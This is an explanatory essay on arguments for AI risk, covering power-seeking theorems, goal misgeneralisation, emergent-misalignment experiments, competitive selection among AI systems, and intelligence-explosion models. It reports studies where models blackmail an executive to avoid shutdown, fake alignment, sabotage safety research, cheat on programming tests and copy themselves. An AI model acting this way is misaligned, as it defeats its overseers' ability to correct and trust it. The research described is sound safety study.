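*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states part of this reasoning mathematically. It describes a world as a finite set of states. At each step, an agent takes an action that moves it to another state, possibly partly by chance. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions to obtain as much reward as possible. The paper asks which actions would be optimal for most reward functions.

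A small case shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent will end up in one of four states and stay there permanently. In one of them it is off, and it can reach the other three only by avoiding shutdown. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these states, and shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them. In the other 18, an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run will avoid shutdown. If there were 99 alternatives to shutdown instead of three, it would avoid shutdown in 99% of the arrangements. The agent doesn't need a survival instinct to do this, because being off is only one of many possible outcomes.

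Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to get what it might want from there:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for *s*, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there. E is the average over possible reward functions. The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of ½. If the agent can either stay in a state or move to one other state that it can never leave, the first state has a power of ⅔, because the larger of two such random numbers is ⅔ on average.

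"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" applies its result to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts kill the player. Under most reward functions that could replace the game's scoring, a player maximising average reward would still avoid the ghosts, because staying alive leaves far more outcomes open.

The theorems need strong assumptions. The world must be finite and fully visible to the agent, and the agent must act perfectly. The options that follow one action must contain a copy of the options that follow the other, so that the two can be compared. The result about shutdown concerns average reward over an unlimited future, although part of it extends to agents that discount the future only slightly. "Most" means most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, with every shuffle counting equally. Turner and colleagues point out that developers don't choose rewards by shuffling, because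 they try to specify good ones. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense.

A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), dropped the assumption of perfect play. It proved similar results for many ways of making decisions, provided that changing their settings could redirect them towards a wide range of outcomes. This brings the theory closer to real systems, but it doesn't establish which outcomes training would direct them towards.

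### Objections to instrumental convergence

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire because he values the money less than the time it would take to earn. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible would fail if it stopped to improve its own mind.

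Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are in effect random. His main change from the earlier work is to let Sia care about how an outcome comes about as well as what it is. For example, if Sia wants to calculate digits of pi, it might prefer not to interrupt the calculation to turn people into computers. Gallow proves that, in any single decision, random desires are equally likely to favour either of two options over the other. If there are *n* options, Sia chooses each with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three options.

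Gallow does find three biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its own desires, and acts that lead to more choices later. The last bias and the theorem of Turner and colleagues have the same basis, which is that a single outcome rarely beats the best of many. But Gallow shows that favouring more choices is different from favouring survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Roulette opens up more future choices, so if Sia's desires are random, it will tend to favour roulette despite the one in six chance of death.

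Other philosophers have challenged different parts of the thesis. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Helena Ward and Jen Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so at no time does it fail to pursue a goal it has. Gallow, by contrast, considers preserving desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. An agent that plans ahead would presumably notice that if it changes its goal today, less of what it now wants will be achieved tomorrow, which seems enough to give it a reason not to change.

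Gallow's results weaken the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome for a machine with random goals. They are much less reassuring about a machine with a large, open-ended goal, because extra resources are nearly always worth having for such a goal. No one plans to choose a machine's goals at random, either. Gallow concludes that researchers should study what desires, if any, future systems are likely to have. That depends on how developers train them.

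### How training can produce unintended goals

Developers of modern AI do not write a goal into the system. They start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. For a language model, they first adjust these numbers until the network is good at predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text. They then fine-tune it by training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and an automatic score for each attempt determines how the numbers change. This process favours whatever behaviour scores well, and two systems with the same score may be pursuing different goals.

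AI systems can develop unintended goals because the score they are trained on is only a proxy for what the developers want. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. Its boat kept catching fire and crashing into others, and never finished the race, but the agent scored about 20% more than human players. Language models have had a similar problem with flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively agreeable, and said that an added reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed.

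Even when the rewards are correct, a system may learn the wrong goal from them. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with *CoinRun*, a game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent kept running skilfully to the right-hand end and often ignored the coin. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same rewards in training, so the researchers could not tell from the scores which goal the agent had learned. A powerful system that skilfully pursues the wrong goal is more dangerous than an incompetent one.

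### Experiments on language models

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a surprising result about generalisation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw the model did not mention. The model then wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised tyrants, gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans, in conversations that had nothing to do with code. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, and the original model never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes, it did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the code was just as insecure but the user had asked for it for educational purposes. So the flaws alone can't explain the change, and it also matters what giving such an answer implies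 about whoever gives it.

Researchers at OpenAI reproduced the effect in other subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other topics, and asked it 44 unrelated questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. Because a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, they suspect that training had activated something already present in the model.

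They looked for it by breaking a model's internal activity down into separate features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models whose inner workings are public. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for the features' origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

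*From shortcuts to sabotage* (Anthropic, 2025) showed that misalignment can also follow from ordinary cheating. Anthropic took a model that knew ways to pass programming tests without solving the problems, and trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from the company's own training. The model learned to cheat, and it also became worse in other ways. It falsely presented itself as aligned in 50% of its responses in one test and sabotaged safety research in 12% of cases in another. When Anthropic told the model during training that the shortcuts were acceptable, it cheated just as often, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared, much as in Betley's experiment with educational code. Wang and colleagues got a milder result from cheating on real coding tasks, with more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment.

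In June 2025 Anthropic tested what models do when people threaten their goals. It gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Instructions not to do such things reduced the rate but did not eliminate it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints a passage in which Anthropic concludes that models from every major provider it tested were sometimes willing to do harm, but says it knew of no such case in real use at the time.

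### Were the scenarios contrived?

An obvious objection to the blackmail test is that Anthropic designed it to make blackmail likely. The model had one piece of compromising information, a deadline and few other options, and Anthropic acknowledged that real situations would rarely be so stark. Language models are trained on many stories in which a character discovers a secret like this and then uses it, so the model may have just been continuing the story. In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute criticized research on AI scheming more broadly, comparing it to 1970s attempts to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, often without proper controls, and credited the animals with more ability than they had shown.

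The objection is right that a rate of 96% in one invented office does not show how often models would blackmail real employers. Whether the models were only playing a part is harder to decide. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 7% of those where it concluded that it was a test. This counts against the idea that models misbehave only when they recognise a fiction, although what a model writes about its beliefs may not reflect what drives its behaviour. A model that is only playing a villain can still do as much damage as one with harmful goals if it controls a real email account.

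The fine-tuning experiments are less open to this objection, because the questions that revealed the misalignment were ordinary ones, but the training was unusual. Few developers deliberately train a model on thousands of harmful answers, and when Wang and colleagues used data written by people instead of by a model, broad misalignment appeared only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent. Anthropic's experiment on cheating used the most realistic training, though its researchers had first taught the model how to cheat. Experts also failed to predict broad misalignment when surveyed, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, which found that general misalignment was a more stable and efficient solution for the model to learn than bad behaviour confined to one subject.

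### Could training on human writing give AI human values?

The idea of a superintelligence obsessed with paperclips predates language models, and in some ways it fits them badly. A language model learns from a vast amount of writing about what people care about, including laws, advice columns and arguments about right and wrong. Developers then train it on human judgements of its answers. Someone who asks such a model to run a paperclip factory doesn't have to explain that it shouldn't kill people. Gallow considers it a fair objection to Bostrom that a system trained for a task is more likely to acquire a desire to do that task than any other particular desire.

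Some experimental evidence also favours this view. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It gave misaligned answers only 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas, and showed no general malice. They also used about 200 harmless examples to completely reverse the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. If a little bad training can give a model a bad character, good training may also have broad effects, and developers do far more good training than bad.

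But human writing also contains bad examples, such as the villains that Vetter and colleagues traced. Human values are not entirely reassuring either. People with great, unchecked power have often abused it, and a machine with a human-like wish for independence might object to working for a company indefinitely. A model may also understand human values well enough to explain why blackmail is wrong and still commit it. And as developers rely more on reinforcement learning over long tasks, models are shaped more by their scores and less by human writing. The case for expecting human-like values is therefore stronger for a system that mostly imitates people than for an agent that has learned mostly by trial and error, like the boat in the lagoon.

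### Could AI do without goals?

Another reply is that a capable machine doesn't need goals. Gallow notes that most technology does its job without wanting anything, and asks why intelligent technology should be different. The engineer K. Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get superhuman abilities from a collection of separate services, each with a limited task. One system might design a bridge and another check the design, and neither would have goals about what happened afterwards.

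Bengio has made the most detailed proposal of this kind. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. The system would consider several competing theories and answer with probabilities, so that it would express doubt where it had little evidence. It would treat what people write as evidence of what they believe or want, rather than imitate it. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build the system, and this research led to the greater optimism he expressed in January 2026.

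He suggests using the system to speed up science and to supervise AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that probability was above a limit people had set. This would be useful even in a world full of agents. The supervisor would only need to predict well, but it would have to be at least as good at foreseeing consequences as the agent is at causing them. Nobody has yet shown this for systems much more capable than people.

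It may also be difficult to keep such a system free of goals. Training that rewards accurate predictions could in principle favour predictions that make themselves come true, so Bengio and his colleagues want to train the system so that it has no incentive to influence the world. But they can't control how other people use it. A company under pressure from competitors could write a short program that repeatedly queries the Scientist AI for the action that would most increase profits and then takes that action. Together, the program and the Scientist AI would be an agent with the goal of increasing profits.

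## Would market and military competition favour AI that displaces people?

A company that turned a goal-free system into a profit-seeking agent would be responding to its competitors. Such competition could produce AI that displaces people even if no AI had that goal. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, makes this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He expects companies and armies to keep and copy whichever AI systems help them beat their rivals, and he thinks those systems will tend to take work and decisions away from people. Building some safe systems would not solve the problem, because other developers could build less safe ones that outcompete them.

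### How natural selection could apply to AI

Natural selection can occur without genes or living things. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions: individuals differ (variation), later individuals resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants spread faster than others (differential fitness).

Hendrycks argues that AI meets all three conditions for natural selection. AI systems vary because developers train many models and customers adapt them to different jobs. Armies and banks, for example, will always need different things from AI. Traits are retained because developers reuse designs, training data and often the trained network itself. Even when they train a model from scratch, they use methods that worked before. Fitness differs because customers buy more of what works and rivals imitate it. In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023),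 an essay for *Time*, Hendrycks gives the example of social media platforms, which refined the recommendation algorithms that kept users watching and dropped the others.

The same process could weaken the restraints on AI. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent never to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also profit from breaking the law. If regulators rarely detect its violations, the second company earns more and others copy its agent.

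Hendrycks's essay also tells the story of a chief executive who lets an AI assistant draft emails and suggest purchases. It does this well, so the executive gives it control of the inbox and then of a bank account. After months without an error, the executive stops checking its work. Companies that delegate less are falling behind, so the executive gives the assistant open-ended tasks such as planning a marketing campaign. Eventually the executive has little control beyond the title. The executive hands over this control willingly, and each step makes sense given what competitors are doing.

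Armies could face a harsher version of this choice. Hendrycks imagines commanders who see a 10% chance of losing control of their AI weapons if they give them more autonomy, but who are certain to lose the war if only the enemy does so. They might well accept the 10% risk. If both sides do, and their risks are independent, there is a 19% chance that at least one loses control, and neither gains an advantage over the other. Both would have been safer if neither had given its weapons more autonomy.

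Hendrycks calls the systems that win such contests "selfish", meaning that their behaviour spreads their own kind, often at others' expense. The word implies no feelings or intentions. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, unknowingly makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat the ant and become the fluke's next host. In the same sense, an AI system that takes over a clerk's job can be selfish even if it only processes invoices. The word is awkward because it covers both a system that spreads by being useful and one that spreads by deceiving its owner.

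### How a small advantage grows

A simple calculation shows how quickly selection could change the mix of AI systems in use. Suppose 1% of them operate with fewer restraints, and their numbers grow 20% faster per period than the rest. A period could be a month or a year. The odds of picking a less restrained system at random start at 1 to 99, and each period multiplies them by 1.2. After *n* periods they are

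odds = (1/99) × 1.2ⁿ

The less restrained systems make up half the total after about 25 periods, when 1.2ⁿ = 99 and the odds reach 1. No individual system has to change for this to happen. The early growth is easy to overlook, because the share is still only 6% after ten periods.

If inspectors find and shut down one in six of the less restrained systems every period and leave the others alone, they exactly cancel the advantage, since 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. The table shows the share of less restrained systems under this rule and some alternatives.

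| Rule from the start | Odds multiplied each period by | After 10 periods | After 25 periods | After 50 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 6% | 49% | 99% |
| Advantage cut to 10% | 1.1 | 3% | 10% | 54% |
| One in six shut down | 1.0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| One in four shut down | 0.9 | 0.4% | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

A rule that only halves the advantage delays the outcome without preventing it. If inspectors start shutting down one in six after 25 periods instead of at the beginning, the share stays at about half, because cancelling an advantage does not undo its past effects. To bring the share down, they would have to shut down more than one in six. At one in four, the share would fall from about half to about a quarter in ten periods.

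The argument depends on the assumption that less restrained systems have a 20% advantage. If customers prefer well-behaved systems, the multiplier is below 1 and the less restrained systems dwindle even without inspectors.

### People as breeders

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think people will choose well-behaved systems. In *The Selfish Machine?*, they accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and people often kill dogs that attack humans, or stop them from breeding, so many breeds are gentle and obedient. Natural selection tends to produce selfish animals when it is blind, meaning that nobody is choosing, whereas AI companies choose which systems to develop, copy and sell. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral",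 copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision.

So far, selection seems to have favoured obedience and helpfulness. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry describes current models as cooperative to the point of being annoyingly cautious and flattering, and quotes an argument that competition to release models has given companies strong incentives to align them better. But the flattery is also a warning, because users may reward it, as they probably did with GPT-4o. Buyers can select only for what they notice, so a system can spread by appearing useful as well as by being useful, as Hendrycks notes.

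In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. But they find the comparison with dogs too reassuring. Boudry quotes them as saying that breeders chose animals for traits that don't affect human control, whereas developers choose AI systems for greater cognitive ability, which narrows the gap that makes control possible. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. That is true, but a program that only plays chess is weak evidence about an agent that can write software and spend money.

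Müller and his co-authors also object that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, and some users will want it to evade filters or attack computers. Boudry answers that thousands of people bred dogs without any central plan, and that their varied preferences produced many different kinds of dog. That answer depends on preferences staying varied, but if most AI users are competing for profit, they may all select for the same traits. Domestication is also not always an example of human control. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) argue in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that domestic species arose from more diverse interactions than the usual picture of human achievement allows.

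In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that even human-controlled breeding of AI can go wrong, because developers judge complex systems by their outward behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that people successfully bred dogs for thousands of years without understanding genetics. But unlike a breeder's mistake, which affected one litter at a time, a hidden flaw in a popular model would be present in millions of copies at once.

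Both sides want to stop AI from going feral, but disagree about how close that is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They concede that this behaviour did not evolve, but think it could make uncontrolled evolution possible. Boudry expects some AI to escape eventually, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He predicts a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI helping to track down the systems that escape. Any ban would need a way to tell which systems it covers. Rana and Singh (2026) propose an "evolvability risk assessment" for this purpose in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*.

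The comparison with breeding is a strong objection to the idea that market competition will give AI a drive to dominate, but a much weaker one to the idea that competition will displace people. Tractors replaced working horses even though farmers chose the tractors and tractors have no desires. Obedient AI could replace employees in the same way. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since an army could breed AI systems to be as lethal as possible.

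### Have developers loosened their restraints?

Hendrycks argues that competition has been eroding safety for decades. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later switched to neural networks, which can do far more but are much harder to understand. Hendrycks sees the switch as a choice of performance over control.

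Other dangerous technologies have become safer under competition. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where passengers avoid airlines they consider unsafe. Security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly legal settlements that contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They argue that nuclear power also became safer, despite predictions that competing suppliers would neglect safety. Regulation helped in both industries, and Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate because it has so many uses and engineers understand it less well.

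Airline passengers are harmed when their plane crashes, but a company that buys an AI agent may lose nothing when the agent harms somebody else. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, says in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) that people tolerate significant AI failures but not airline crashes.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published safety frameworks in which they promise to test models for dangerous abilities and hold back those that cross a threshold. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) points out that each company writes its own thresholds, judges its own compliance and can change the rules. OpenAI has added a clause that lets it lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model first. According to Voss's *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*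 (2026), Anthropic weakened its framework in February 2026 under competitive pressure. In July, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that an outside review had found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

OpenAI's clause comes close to putting Hendrycks's argument in writing, because it allows the least careful developer to influence how careful OpenAI is.

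But companies have also kept restraints that cost them money. Voss reports that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon blacklisted the company in response. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run after cybersecurity researchers rated its model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" under the company's own framework. Some business customers lost access in the middle of a task.

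These decisions show that competition does not dictate everything a developer does. But Hendrycks's argument is about what happens to developers that hold back, and the Pentagon, a powerful customer, punished one for doing so. A federal judge ruled the blacklisting unlawful in August. Like the inspectors in the example above, the ruling made holding back less of a disadvantage. The cases suggest that developers have loosened some written promises under pressure but still make exceptions for safety, even when doing so hurts them, though they can stop making any exceptions that are voluntary.

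### Could rivals agree to hold back?

Developers could avoid the problem if they all held back together, and Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented coordination could prevent natural selection from taking hold. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. A month later, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) described an apparent lull among the leading developers but noted that they had no formal agreement.

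On 12 September, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace of AI development within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. The companies had privately discussed creating a joint safety body, according to International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026).

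Fierce rivals can therefore at least agree in public that they should slow down, but it is harder to make such an agreement hold. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their statements were a bid for favourable regulation or an election-season ploy. Huamani and Chan list competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. By early December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a second essay on the subject. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes its proposals for legislation, which include a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and discusses voluntary action by Anthropic.

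Amodei acknowledges a limit to what US companies can do by themselves. In a passage Berkowitz quotes, he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian governments, chiefly China's, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. Small developers at home could pose the same problem. In the calculation above, the less restrained systems began as only 1% of the total, so an agreement covering the other 99% would still fail if the outsiders kept their advantage. The largest companies would have to bring in nearly everyone or make sure that nobody gained by staying out. Doing that across borders would probably require a treaty.

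## How fast could AI move from matching people to far exceeding them?

A treaty on AI would take years to negotiate, so its value depends on how much AI changes in the meantime. If AI took thirty years to go from matching human experts to far exceeding them, governments could study each generation of systems, correct their own mistakes and pass new laws. If it took one year, a parliament might still be debating a system that was already obsolete. Richards and his co-authors expect each step towards an economy run by machines to give people a chance to intervene, but that chance would be much less useful if the steps came weeks apart.

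### The feedback loop

Good expected the successors of his ultraintelligent machine to design still better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner quotes the passage in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of Situational Awareness, and expects hundreds of millions of automated researchers to compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less.

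Good's reasoning doesn't establish how fast AI would improve. If each improvement were ten times harder to find than the last, machines could keep improving themselves indefinitely and still progress slowly.

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published on 28 September 2026, defines an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Alan Chan and Christoph Winter wrote it with many others, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Only thousands of people now do research on the most advanced AI. A company can run many copies of an AI system in parallel, so automating this research could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, who would then help build better successors. Chan and his co-authors call the evidence for a radical acceleration preliminary, but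 they want governments to start monitoring automated research now.

They also warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another, and both double the performance of their systems every year. The leader's systems are about 19% better. If performance doubled every week instead, the same three-month lead would amount to 13 doublings, making the leader's systems about 8,000 times better.

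AI already does a good deal of this research. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the number of lines, not their quality. These figures describe how much work AI does, but the feedback loop depends more on whether that work makes AI improve faster.

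### Is AI improving faster?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

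The measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to such tests less than its rivals do.

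AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate is narrower because it covers only well-specified tasks, which AI does best.

The cause of the speed-up matters as much as its size, because Anthropic's AI could also have improved faster if the company had hired more people or bought more chips, without better AI being the cause. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain it. METR thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025, however. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information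 that could speed up other developers.

Anthropic will have crossed its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" when its models improve twice as fast as their best sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research, provided that automation plausibly explains the difference. In the documents for its sale of shares, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, calls it the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met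 its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress.

### When does the loop accelerate?

An intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to make the next one come sooner, so a single doubling of the pace would not be enough. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) worked out the conditions under which this would happen if AI did all AI research and the supply of chips stayed fixed. Better software would then be the only source of progress. It would also enlarge the AI research workforce, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research.

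The result depends on a number, *r*. It is the number of times software performance doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far. One doubling of performance therefore requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), and each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the doubling before it. But the workforce also gets twice as much done in a given time, so

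next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = last doubling time × 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*)

If *r* is 1, the larger workforce exactly offsets the harder problems, and every doubling takes the same time. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. The table shows how long it would take to improve software a thousandfold and a millionfold if the first doubling took three months.

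| *r* | Time for each doubling | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Twenty doublings (about 1,000,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer than the last | 6.2 years | 41 years |
| 1 | same as the last | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter than the last | 1.6 years | 2.1 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter than the last | 10 months | 10 months |

To estimate *r*, Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software had been improving with how fast research effort, measured by the number of human researchers, had been growing. They concluded that software had probably improved faster, which puts *r* above 1. But the estimate is very uncertain. A 2025 follow-up by Davidson and Thomas Houlden used values from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. At 0.4, each doubling takes almost three times as long as the last, and at 3.6 it takes about 40% less time.

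The historical data also come from a period when researchers had more chips every year. Some of the progress that Eth and Davidson attribute to research effort may have come from the extra chips. If so, *r* would be lower once the chip supply stopped growing.

The supply of computing power might keep growing, however. *Three types of intelligence explosion* adds two more feedback loops, in which AI designs better chips and AI produces more of them. These would be slower than improving software, because factories take time to build. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, meaning growth that heads towards infinity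 at a definite date.

### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He argues that good ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. In his best example, doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip every two years took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as it had in the early 1970s. An intelligence explosion would need growth to accelerate over a long period, and Thorstad thinks a claim this unusual needs much stronger evidence than its defenders have offered.

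Eth and Davidson's model already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, since each doubling of the software takes more research than the one before. The history of chips shows that returns diminish, but the human workforce behind it grew slowly, while an automated workforce would double whenever its software did. The chip industry's experience therefore can't settle the key question for AI software, which is whether returns diminish faster than the workforce grows.

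Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance. A chess program, for example, gains a roughly fixed number of rating points each time its hardware speed doubles. This is a good reason not to read the table as a forecast of intelligence, since software that is a thousand times more efficient may be far less than a thousand times more intelligent. But steady gains were enough to take chess programs far beyond the best human players.

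### Computing power and training time

Researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use chips. If a company added a million automated researchers without adding chips, most of the researchers would spend their time waiting to run experiments.

Cotra roughly estimates from METR's result that AI is already multiplying researchers' labour by about ten, close to the figure of 12 that Anthropic staff have informally reported. AI progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, so doubling the rate of discovery with the same chips takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Sustaining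 the faster pace takes even more labour, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner.

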